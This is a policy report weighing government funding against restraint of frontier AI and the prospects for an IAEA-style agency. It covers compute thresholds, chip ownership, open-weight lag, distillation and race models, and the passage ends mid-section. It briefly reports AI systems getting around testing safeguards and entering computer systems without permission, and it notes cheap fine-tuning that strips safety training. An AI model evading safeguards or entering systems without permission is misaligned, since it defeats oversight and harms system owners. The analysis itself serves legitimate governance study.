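# Should governments fund or restrain AI development, and would an agency like the IAEA work for AI?

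## What is the dispute, and what does the IAEA do?

Private companies build most of the world's advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and governments disagree about whether to fund that work, limit it, or do both. The dispute is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, which can write, program and analyse across many fields. A developer is any company, laboratory, state body or person that trains or substantially modifies such a model. Some politicians and executives want an international body for frontier AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which since 1957 has promoted peaceful nuclear technology and checked that states do not use it to make weapons.

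In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, says it aims to deliver benefits including scientific progress and economic growth. On the same day, 22 leaders from twenty states and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland. They agree that AI could improve lives and strengthen economies, but point out that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world computer systems without permission. The Romanian outlet DCNews, citing Politico, reports in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* that the call's initiators had in mind an attack by autonomous AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Such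 attacks cross borders easily, so a state can suffer harm from a model whose developer it has no power to regulate.

A government that slows its own developers must also consider rivals abroad who are building the same technology. OpenAI has faced a similar problem as a single company. It paused the training and testing of its most powerful models in September 2026, and by late November it was citing the resulting competitive disadvantage as an argument for limits on the whole industry, according to UA.News' *OpenAI proposes limits for the development of superintelligent AI*, which relays Anadolu Agency. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia oppose such industry-wide rules because they think the rules would mainly shield today's leading companies from competition, Inc. Russia reports, citing The Information. OpenAI, Zuckerberg and Huang all have money at stake,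 which is a reason to judge the arguments apart from the people who make them.

The campaigner Miotti (2026) would go much further than OpenAI. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* calls for an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. The 22 leaders ask for mandatory testing and common standards but, as DCNews points out, do not ask anyone to halt or slow research.

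### Four decisions

Much of the argument runs together four decisions that a government can take separately:

1. Whether to fund domestic developers, for instance through grants, public computing centres or purchase contracts.
2. Whether to restrain domestic developers, for instance through compulsory tests, licences or a ban on some kinds of training.
3. Whether to help foreign developers (companies, laboratories or governments abroad) with money, equipment or expertise.
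4. Whether to restrain foreign developers, for instance through export controls, which are legal limits on sending goods, software or technical knowledge to foreign recipients.

Answering one of these does not settle the others, and published proposals combine answers in different ways. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), proposes that states regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI broadly, and together withhold essential inputs from states that stay outside the arrangement. (Sharing benefits could mean giving others access to finished models without helping them build frontier models.) Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States use AI to become more competitive, keep dangerous AI from rogue actors, and rely on the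 threat of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance through superintelligence. Both proposals restrict what some foreigners can obtain, but for companies at home, O'Keefe emphasizes regulation while Hendrycks and colleagues emphasize competitiveness.

The line between domestic and foreign is less clear than the list suggests. A host state is the state whose law governs a developer or the data centre it uses, so a company with its head office in one country and its computers in another has two host states. Export controls can also apply to domestic developers. Inc. Russia reports that in June 2026 the United States imposed export restrictions on Anthropic, an American developer, over possible vulnerabilities in its Fable model, and that the company then closed access to the model for a time.

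A government can also fund and restrain AI development at the same time. For example, it could pay university groups to find better ways of monitoring AI systems while forbidding any company to begin an exceptionally large training run until it has shown that its safeguards work. These policies do not conflict, because they apply to different activities, and the funded research may produce the tests on which the prohibition depends. Requiring independent evaluation achieves little in a country without qualified evaluators. In a published call, the Finnish president accordingly asks companies for mandatory testing and asks governments to ensure that every region has access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.

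Governments have a reason to be careful with safety funding that comes without limits. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work Hatz summarises, modelled a technology race between rivals and found that investment in safety can raise the total risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner. This theoretical result does not show that safety grants have had that effect in practice, but it suggests that a government should consider how developers will act when its funding makes them more confident.

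### What a rule can take hold of

To restrain AI development, officials need something to restrict that they can identify and preferably measure. An AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, a computer runs the model on huge numbers of examples and adjusts the weights a little each time to improve the output. The weights then hold what the model has learned, so anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

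Compute is the computing power that a developer uses to train or run a model. Engineers count the total for a training run in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models puts the total at six operations for each weight and each token (a word or a fragment of a word) in the training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

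Training a model with 100 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text would thus take about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. If a government set the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the rule would not apply to this model unless it were trained on more text. Doubling the text, for example, would raise the compute to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

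A compute threshold is attractive because developers can estimate the figure before training starts, whereas they can learn what a model can do only by testing it. But compute is an indirect measure of danger. Better methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will gradually miss models that it once would have caught. The 22 leaders speak of capability thresholds, which base rules on what a model can do. OpenAI would base its first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to UA.News.

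Whether a model's weights are public also matters a great deal. Many developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, which they can later withdraw. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. These developers cannot recall the copies, so a restriction on who may have the model must take effect before publication. Publication also helps foreign developers, even if no government decided to help them.

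This ease of copying is one reason for doubt about an AI agency. Vadim Kozyulin of the Diplomatic Academy of Russia's foreign ministry told Lenta.ru that an AI counterpart to the IAEA is unlikely because the spread of the technology is so hard to control (*Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили*, 2026). Proposals modeled on nuclear controls tend to depend on controlling something physical. Hatz finds that they concentrate on the supply of advanced chips, which play the role that uranium and plutonium play for the IAEA.

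### The IAEA in outline

US President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations (UN) General Assembly on 8 December 1953. Eighty-one nations approved its founding treaty, the Statute, in October 1956, and it entered into force on 29 July 1957 (IAEA Bulletin, *Milestones in the History of the IAEA*, 2016). The agency is based in Vienna and is an autonomous organisation within the UN system.

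On its history page, the IAEA describes a "dual mission – to promote and control the Atom". Under Article II of its Statute, the agency is to "accelerate and enlarge the contribution of atomic energy to peace, health and prosperity" and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance does not further any military purpose.

The Statute links the two tasks. A member that wants help with a project, such as a research reactor, sends the agency a request explaining the purpose and extent of the work. The Board of Governors, the agency's executive body, considers whether the project is useful and feasible, whether the plans and safety standards are adequate, and whether the member could get what it needs without help. If the Board approves, the agency and the member sign an agreement. The member receives materials, equipment or services. In return, it promises not to use them for any military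 purpose and accepts safeguards, the IAEA's system of declarations, measurements and inspections. Safeguards are a form of verification, which means that someone other than the party concerned checks whether it is keeping a rule or promise. In terms of the four decisions above, the agency uses the same agreement to help foreign programmes and to restrain them.

Only states can join the IAEA, and its *List of Member States* (2024) shows 180 members as of 15 November 2024. Each has one vote in the General Conference, which meets every year. Some seats on the Board of Governors go to the members most advanced in nuclear technology, and the General Conference elects members to the others with regional balance in mind. No state has a veto on the Board, though the budget needs a two-thirds majority.

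Joining the agency does not by itself open a country to full inspection. Under the Statute, safeguards cover projects that the agency assists, together with activities for which states ask for them. The wider duty comes from a separate agreement, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which governments signed in 1968 and which took effect on 5 March 1970, more than twelve years after the agency's founding. The text is available as UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, UNODA being the UN's disarmament office. The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had manufactured and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and it gives these states different duties from the rest:

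| Matter | Nuclear-weapon states | Non-nuclear-weapon states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Must not transfer them to anyone, or help other states to acquire them | Must not receive, make or otherwise acquire them |
| IAEA safeguards | The treaty imposes no duty to accept them | Must accept them on all nuclear material in peaceful activities |
| Exports | Must not supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards apply | Same duty |
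| Peaceful use | Have a right to it, and must help the exchange of equipment and knowledge | Same right and duty |
| Disarmament | Must pursue negotiations in good faith | Same duty |

Non-nuclear-weapon states must accept safeguards on peaceful nuclear activity in their territory, under their jurisdiction, or under their control anywhere. Many have also agreed to an Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA more information and access than basic safeguards do.

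The cut-off date determined which states could join the NPT as nuclear-weapon states. China, which first tested a weapon in October 1964, qualified, as did the United States, Russia, Britain and France. India first tested in May 1974, according to ABC 17 News, so it could join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. India, Israel and Pakistan have belonged to the IAEA since 1957 but never signed the NPT. A state can also accept safeguards without joining the agency. The IAEA (2025) reports that it applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, more than it had members, and carried out over 3,000 inspections at more than 1,300 facilities. North Korea left the IAEA in 1994, and any party may withdraw from the NPT with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests.

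If inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to correct the violation and informs all members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the IAEA's Statute allows the Board to cut off assistance and ask for the return of materials and equipment. The General Conference may also suspend a persistent violator from the privileges of membership. These measures withdraw what the agency or its members have provided, so they put little pressure on a state that does not need it. The agency cannot fine a government, impose trade sanctions or shut down a facility by force.

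Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, concludes that enforcement often depends on the preferences of individual states, especially the great powers. In Wasil's example, IAEA inspectors investigated Iran's secret nuclear programme and found a breach of the NPT, but the pressure on Iran came from economic sanctions after the case had reached the Security Council.

The phrase "IAEA for AI" covers any proposed international body that would set standards for frontier AI and inspect for compliance. According to Wasil, most versions would also spread the benefits of AI around the world, and some would track advanced chips much as the IAEA tracks uranium. The 22 leaders ask only that UN members explore an institution that can set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. President Stubb of Finland told Politico that he would prefer something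 like the IAEA within the UN but is open to other forms, DCNews reports. The statement binds no one, creates no agency and leaves the thresholds undefined. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

A common objection to all such plans is that the IAEA deals with states, while private actors build most frontier AI. States join the agency, sign its agreements and answer to its Board. Hatz finds this objection in Stewart (2023), Sepasspour (2023), and Klyman and Piliero (2024), which all list the role of non-state actors in research and development as a difference between AI and nuclear technology.

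## Who develops advanced AI, and how fast does the ability spread?

The objection that "individual actors", rather than states, build AI can mean that private companies own the technology, that many organisations each decide for themselves what to build, or that one person working alone could build a dangerous model. A large company has offices, data centres and bank accounts in some state's territory, so officials know where to find it. Thousands of small laboratories would be much harder to supervise, and a person with a home computer would be harder still.

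### Who owns the computers

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) compiles data on 500 systems, each with chips suited to AI training and at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the share of governments and universities fell from about 60% to about 15%. (The rest had mixed ownership.) The leading system in 2019 was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which cost about $200 million in 2025 prices. By March 2025 it was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. Colossus has 200,000 AI chips, its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it needs as much power as 250,000 households.

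The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact shares are uncertain. Companies tend to publish less about their machines than governments do, so the true private share may be higher.

A few companies hold most of the private capacity. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Google alone holds around a quarter of the compute chipmakers have sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital expenditure by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Epoch AI puts total AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year.

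Academic institutions released most machine learning models in 2014, but by 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked, according to Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*.

The claim about private ownership is therefore correct, but states still have authority over the machines because every data centre is in some state's territory. The United States hosted about 75% of the total performance of the supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues recorded, and China hosted about 15%. Most countries host little of this computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins in which only 30 countries had public cloud regions offering GPUs, the chips developers most often use for AI.

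States also influence the supply of chips and power. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips and depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. A few governments can therefore restrict who buys the chips, although smugglers get some through. China's own production is still small. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Pilz and colleagues project that the leading supercomputer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts if current trends continue, about the output of nine nuclear reactors. No company could obtain that much power without permits from public authorities.

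Governments are customers too. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists "enterprise and government solutions" among the main revenue streams of China's leading AI firms.

### How many organisations decide

Few organisations can train a frontier model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five of the top developers used at the end of 2025. It measures compute of all kinds in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

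| Developer | Median estimate, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. World capacity had passed 15 million by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so the five used roughly two-fifths of it. Other companies and cloud customers used the rest, much of which could in principle go to training.

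OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. So either the developer or the cloud provider can often stop a training run, and a government could apply its rules to either one.

Epoch also counts six leading AI companies in China, which brings the total to eleven. Together, the Chinese companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute than two of the Chinese companies, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined.

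Eleven is a rough figure, since the list depends on where one draws the line, but a regulator could visit all of them in a month. They are hard to restrain because the leaders are so close together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests of AI ability to place 179 models on a single scale. The ten best models, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, lay within about 0.2 units of each other, or about four months of progress at the frontier's pace of 0.55 units a year. The gap at the top was still narrow in September 2026, when Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 on its own index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164. If one of these developers stopped work, a rival would probably reach the same point within months, so a rule that binds only one of them achieves little.

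### What one person can do

Nobody working alone can train a frontier model from scratch, because of the hardware that it takes. Besides the rule of thumb that uses weights and tokens, one can calculate training compute from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of its peak speed that a chip delivers in practice. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40% utilisation, it delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. A 100-day training run lasts 8.64 million seconds, so each chip contributes about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. Completing 10²⁶ FLOP in that time therefore takes about 29,000 chips.

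This is a realistic size for a recent frontier model. Epoch AI's speculative estimates for two 2025 models are 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. Colossus cost about $35,000 per chip, including the other hardware in the system. At that price, 29,000 chips cost about $1 billion, not counting the building, electricity or staff. Renting would cost less than buying, but a private individual could not easily rent 29,000 chips for 100 days without the provider noticing.

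A lone person can obtain a finished model and change it, which takes very different resources from developing one. This difference matters a great deal for any control regime.

### Open weights and cheap modification

What matters to a government here is how long open-weight models take to match a new capability.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models lagged the world's leading models by an average of four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Requiring the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the leading model would raise the average to six months. An earlier Epoch estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

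The real lag may be longer, for two reasons. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones. Some developers of closed models do not release their most capable models, so Epoch cannot include those in the comparison.

A single average can also hide differences between abilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked at how well models can carry out cyberattacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports AISI's results. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2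 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 could break into a well-protected company. AISI cautions against extending the results to other capabilities, and says they do not predict whether open models will match the large jump in cyber ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a cyber lag of six to seven months in October 2026, for the newer GLM-5.3. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so Epoch's higher figure is not good evidence that the lag has grown since July.

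Modifying an open-weight model is cheap. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can undo this with fine-tuning, which is further training on a small number of examples. Gomes cites an experiment by Qi and colleagues in which ten examples compromised a model's safety training for less than $0.20. Qi and colleagues did this through OpenAI's paid service as well as with an open-weight model, so closed models are also vulnerable if the developer lets customers fine-tune them. Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, however, OpenAI can monitor its customers and close their accounts.

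Individuals can get the hardware too. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Larger models need rented machines, but an individual can sometimes afford those as well. In October 2026, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each.

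Lone individuals thus matter as users of frontier models but not as trainers of them, and they depend on somebody else's decision to publish. Moonshot, another Chinese company, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train its open-weight model Kimi K2.5, by Epoch's estimate. By the formula above, that is almost 1,700 H100 chips running for 100 days, or nearly $60 million of hardware at Colossus's price per chip. Only a well-funded organisation can give away a model like that. If the few companies that now do so stopped, individuals would keep the models they already have but would wait much longer for better ones.

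### Distillation

A developer can also learn from a competitor's model without having its weights, through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The developer sends the competitor's model many questions, records the answers (and the reasoning, if it is visible), and trains a new model to produce similar text. Producing equally good training material from scratch would take much more compute or many hours of expert labour.

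Distillation requires only the access that an ordinary customer has, so keeping the weights secret does not prevent it. Fast Company Middle East reports Google's complaint that one actor prompted its Gemini model more than 100,000 times to extract how it reasons. A company can look for such patterns and block the accounts, but a distillation request may look exactly like a legitimate one. Foreign firms' use of the technique has also led to disputes between governments.

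Distillation trains a new model to imitate an existing one, so a developer that wants to overtake the leaders must also find some other source of improvement. Distillation shortens the time between the first model with a given ability and the next few, but does much less to speed up development of the first.

### More efficient training

Even a developer who copies nobody will need less compute as methods improve. Researchers disagree about how much less.

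*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) finds that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year. Ho and colleagues, using their combined scale, estimate a reduction of about sixfold a year. The highest estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours international limits on AI development.

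The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The estimate of three times a year rests on models from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. MIRI's analysis covers 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages of training, which have become more important. It also measures catching up, by fitting a line through the models that needed the least compute for their level of ability at the time. Such models may owe some of their scores to tuning for the tests or to distillation from a stronger model. Newer models also tend to reason at length before answering, which uses compute that is not counted in the training total. MIRI's range therefore probably overstates the gains from better methods alone, though it may fairly describe how quickly followers reach an old level of ability.

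A single pair of models in Epoch's data gives only a rough check. GPT-4, from March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and scored 126 on Epoch's index. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much, and scored 133. Because DeepSeek-V3 scored higher with less compute, the compute needed to match GPT-4's score fell by a factor of at least 2.8 a year.

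The table applies each rate for three years to the 10²⁶ FLOP run above. The hardware prices are again based on $35,000 per chip.

| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | H100 chips for a 100-day run | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁶ FLOP | 29,000 | $1 billion |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,070 | $37.5 million |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 134 | $4.7 million |
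| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 7 | $250,000 |
| 60 times | 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 1, for only 13 days | $35,000 |

At three times a year, training a model with the same capability would still take a company or a government three years later. At six times, a small firm could afford it. At MIRI's rates, an individual could, and the claim about lone individuals would then be true of training too.

These numbers depend on several assumptions. The calculation keeps the chip, its price and its utilisation constant, but by Pilz and colleagues' figures, chip performance at this precision grows by a factor of about 1.4 a year, which would cut the numbers of chips by more than half over three years. The calculation also assumes that the follower knows the better methods and has suitable data, and that efficiency keeps improving at the same rate while the training run shrinks. The total covers only the final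 training run, not the earlier experiments, which took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

That last assumption is doubtful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that improvements in method help large runs much more than small ones. An earlier estimate put the gain over ten years at 22,000-fold, but for runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP it may have been about 20-fold, less than the gain from better hardware. Most of the measured improvement came from adopting the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The lower rows of the table are therefore the least certain. Epoch AI also says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the existing estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that better training data may account for most of the gains.

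Even the slower rates make a fixed compute threshold less reliable. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The run in the example starts at ten times that amount. A follower could match its capability while staying below the threshold after about two years if efficiency triples each year, or after 15 months if it improves sixfold each year. Kimi K2.5 is already below the threshold, at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though it scores far above GPT-4, which exceeds it. Lowering the threshold would catch such models along with many harmless ones. Epoch AI warns that regulators may instead need to raise it over time, or else deal with a great many qualifying models, as developers train more large ones.

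### Training across distant sites

A developer can divide a large training run among several data centres, though regulators who look for such runs usually imagine a single enormous one. In one common arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model and trains it on a different part of the text. The sites then exchange their adjustments to the weights and combine them, so all the copies stay the same. Long-distance connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre, so engineers try to make the exchanges smaller or less frequent.

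According to Pilz and colleagues, Google DeepMind reportedly trained Gemini 1.0 across several supercomputers, and OpenAI reportedly did the same with GPT-4.5. They expect this to become more common because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. They suggest that a company's total compute may become a better measure of its training capacity than the size of its largest supercomputer.

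Both examples involve rich companies using large data centres, so they do not show that a network of hobbyists could train a frontier model, which would still require the equivalent of tens of thousands of H100 chips. It is more plausible that a company or state would spread a forbidden training run over many modest sites to avoid attention, making it harder for inspectors to count the chips. In April 2026 MIRI considered whether such covert training could undermine an international agreement.

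### How much time controls can buy

Restricting large clusters may still be useful even though AI abilities spread, because the newest abilities still need the largest clusters. Leading developers also benefit from better methods. Pilz and colleagues report that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold to fivefold a year. If efficiency also improves threefold a year, the leaders' effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold annually, while that of a follower whose cluster stays the same size grows only threefold.

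Better methods may also depend on large clusters. Researchers at the University of Chicago's XLab, writing for Epoch AI, reviewed past algorithmic advances and found that the most important ones took large amounts of compute to develop and validate. Small experiments did not show their value. If that holds, a government that limits the largest clusters would slow both frontier models and the discoveries that later help followers. The newsletter Interconnects similarly observes that open models are always catching up because the best closed models keep making new tasks possible.

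According to AI Frontiers' commentary, export controls give a country time, but restricting the most advanced models probably can't do much more. If the open models that follow close behind are good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes, such restrictions won't affect the important uses. There is some evidence for this in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, where Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) consider the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth.

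How serious this is depends on the danger. A limit on frontier training comes too late for harms that existing open models can already cause, but it delays the ability to cause harms that would require the next generation of models. The open-model lag then gives others more time to prepare, which is how AISI regards it. While only closed models can find a certain kind of software flaw, defenders with access to them can repair the flaws before attackers have an open model that can find them too. On current estimates, defenders have four to seven months, which helps only if they make the repairs.

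A government that wants a longer delay would have to influence whether companies publish weights as well as whether they train models. Again, only a few companies are involved, but most of those behind the leading open-weight models in these comparisons are Chinese, including Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The Chinese government can regulate them as domestic companies, but the US and the EU cannot.

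## When should a government fund AI development?

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. A government that spent $10 billion would add about 1.4% to that. Public money on this scale will hardly change the total amount of AI development, so the case for it depends on whether it funds work that companies would not otherwise do.

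### What companies leave undone

A company pays for research when it expects to earn the cost back. But research often helps people who paid nothing for it, such as competitors who read the published results. Economists call these benefits spillovers. Because a company ignores them when it decides what to fund, it turns down some projects that would be worth more to society than they cost. This is the usual argument for public science funding, and it is stronger for datasets, basic methods and tests that anyone can use than for a chatbot that a company can sell.

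A further problem for safety research is that a developer bears only part of the harm if its system causes a disaster. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, point out that such a developer may move money from safety to performance to be first. Companies pay for the safety their customers want, since few people would buy a self-driving car that often crashes. They have less reason to pay for protecting strangers, for instance by testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

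Universities own few large AI computers, and researchers without enough computing power cannot repeat a company's experiment to check the result. Government-funded computing time could help them do this. It could also support tools for languages or diseases that have few paying customers.

Governments also fund AI for national security. A state may want AI models that run on its secret networks, a supply of chips that no foreign government can cut off, or a capability before a rival has it. In a mathematical model by RAND, an American research institute, states weigh the advantage of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, against dangers such as losing control of it. The model suggests that states will continue to have an incentive to speed up development. A government can therefore have a good reason to spend even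 if its spending leads rivals to take the same risks.

### Why funding should be selective

AI has harmful side effects as well as useful ones, and developers bear only part of either. One can write the value of a project as

value to society = developer's profit + benefits to others − harms to others

A grant makes sense when a project would benefit society overall but lose money for its developer. Suppose a small company could build a tool for repairing hospital software, but would lose $10 million doing so. Hospitals and patients would gain $30 million, and the expected harm from misuse is $5 million. The project would have a net value to society of $15 million, and a grant of slightly more than $10 million would make it happen. Now suppose a large developer expects a $40 million profit from a new model that would bring others $30 million in benefits and $80 million in expected harm. The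 model would be a net loss to society of $10 million. The developer would build it without a subsidy, and a subsidy would only make it bigger or get it built sooner.

The two projects together are worth $5 million, so an official who thinks of both just as "AI" might fund the harmful one along with the useful one. In practice, nobody has such exact figures, especially for the harms, but officials can often tell which kinds of work are more like the first project.

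There is also an argument for funding AI broadly. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes a model by Aschenbrenner in which inventors can work on conventional or safety technology, and a larger economy runs a greater risk of catastrophe each year. Faster growth can still reduce the total risk, because a society that gets rich sooner also starts spending heavily on safety sooner. For example, a 1% annual risk over 50 years adds up to about a 39% chance of catastrophe, while a 1.5% annual risk over 20 years adds up to about 26%. The argument depends on society actually starting to spend heavily on safety. A government can bring that spending forward by funding safety research directly, without also speeding up the dangerous work.

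Selective funding is harder when the same research serves both safety and commercial purposes. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who thought that invention and development were hardly separable from the underlying science. He was arguing against bans, but the difficulty applies to grants too. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. Safety researchers helped develop this method, and it also made chatbots much easier to sell. Governments can more easily be selective when they fund work with little commercial use, such as independent testing, protection of model weights against theft, and early detection of new pathogens.

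### Does public money replace private money?

Public funding crowds out private funding when companies spend less of their own money because of it. A company may accept a grant for work it had already planned and spend the money it saves on something else. A government can also outbid companies for researchers or chips. Only a few factories make advanced AI chips, so in the short run a public order may just make a private buyer wait longer.

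The best-known evidence against crowding out comes from military research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) compared government research funding with the private research spending that followed it, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on firms in France. A simple comparison could mislead, because governments may favour industries that are already growing or try to rescue those in decline. The study therefore estimated each industry's defence research funding from the country's overall defence research budget and the industry's usual share of it. When a government raises that budget after an attack or a change of strategy, aerospace firms get more money for reasons that have little to do with their own research plans.

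They found crowding in, the opposite of crowding out. When government funding rose by 10%, privately funded research rose by roughly 5%.

The estimate describes ordinary changes in industries where the state is an important funder, so it would be a mistake to apply its percentage to frontier AI, where public money is far smaller in proportion. If an industry spends $100 million of its own money on research and the government adds $20 million, a 10% increase in public funding is $2 million and goes with $5 million more from companies. On the same percentage, doubling a $5 billion public programme for frontier AI would add 50% to the four companies' $725 billion, or more than $360 billion. That is absurd, even allowing for most of the $725 billion being for buildings and equipment rather than research.

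It also treats more private research as a success. That is reasonable for safety testing or medical AI, where a public grant that attracts private money does more good than the grant would alone. But if a grant to a frontier developer leads its rivals to spend more on the same race, a government may want to avoid this crowding in.

### How funding changes a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

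Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team with e = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with e = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

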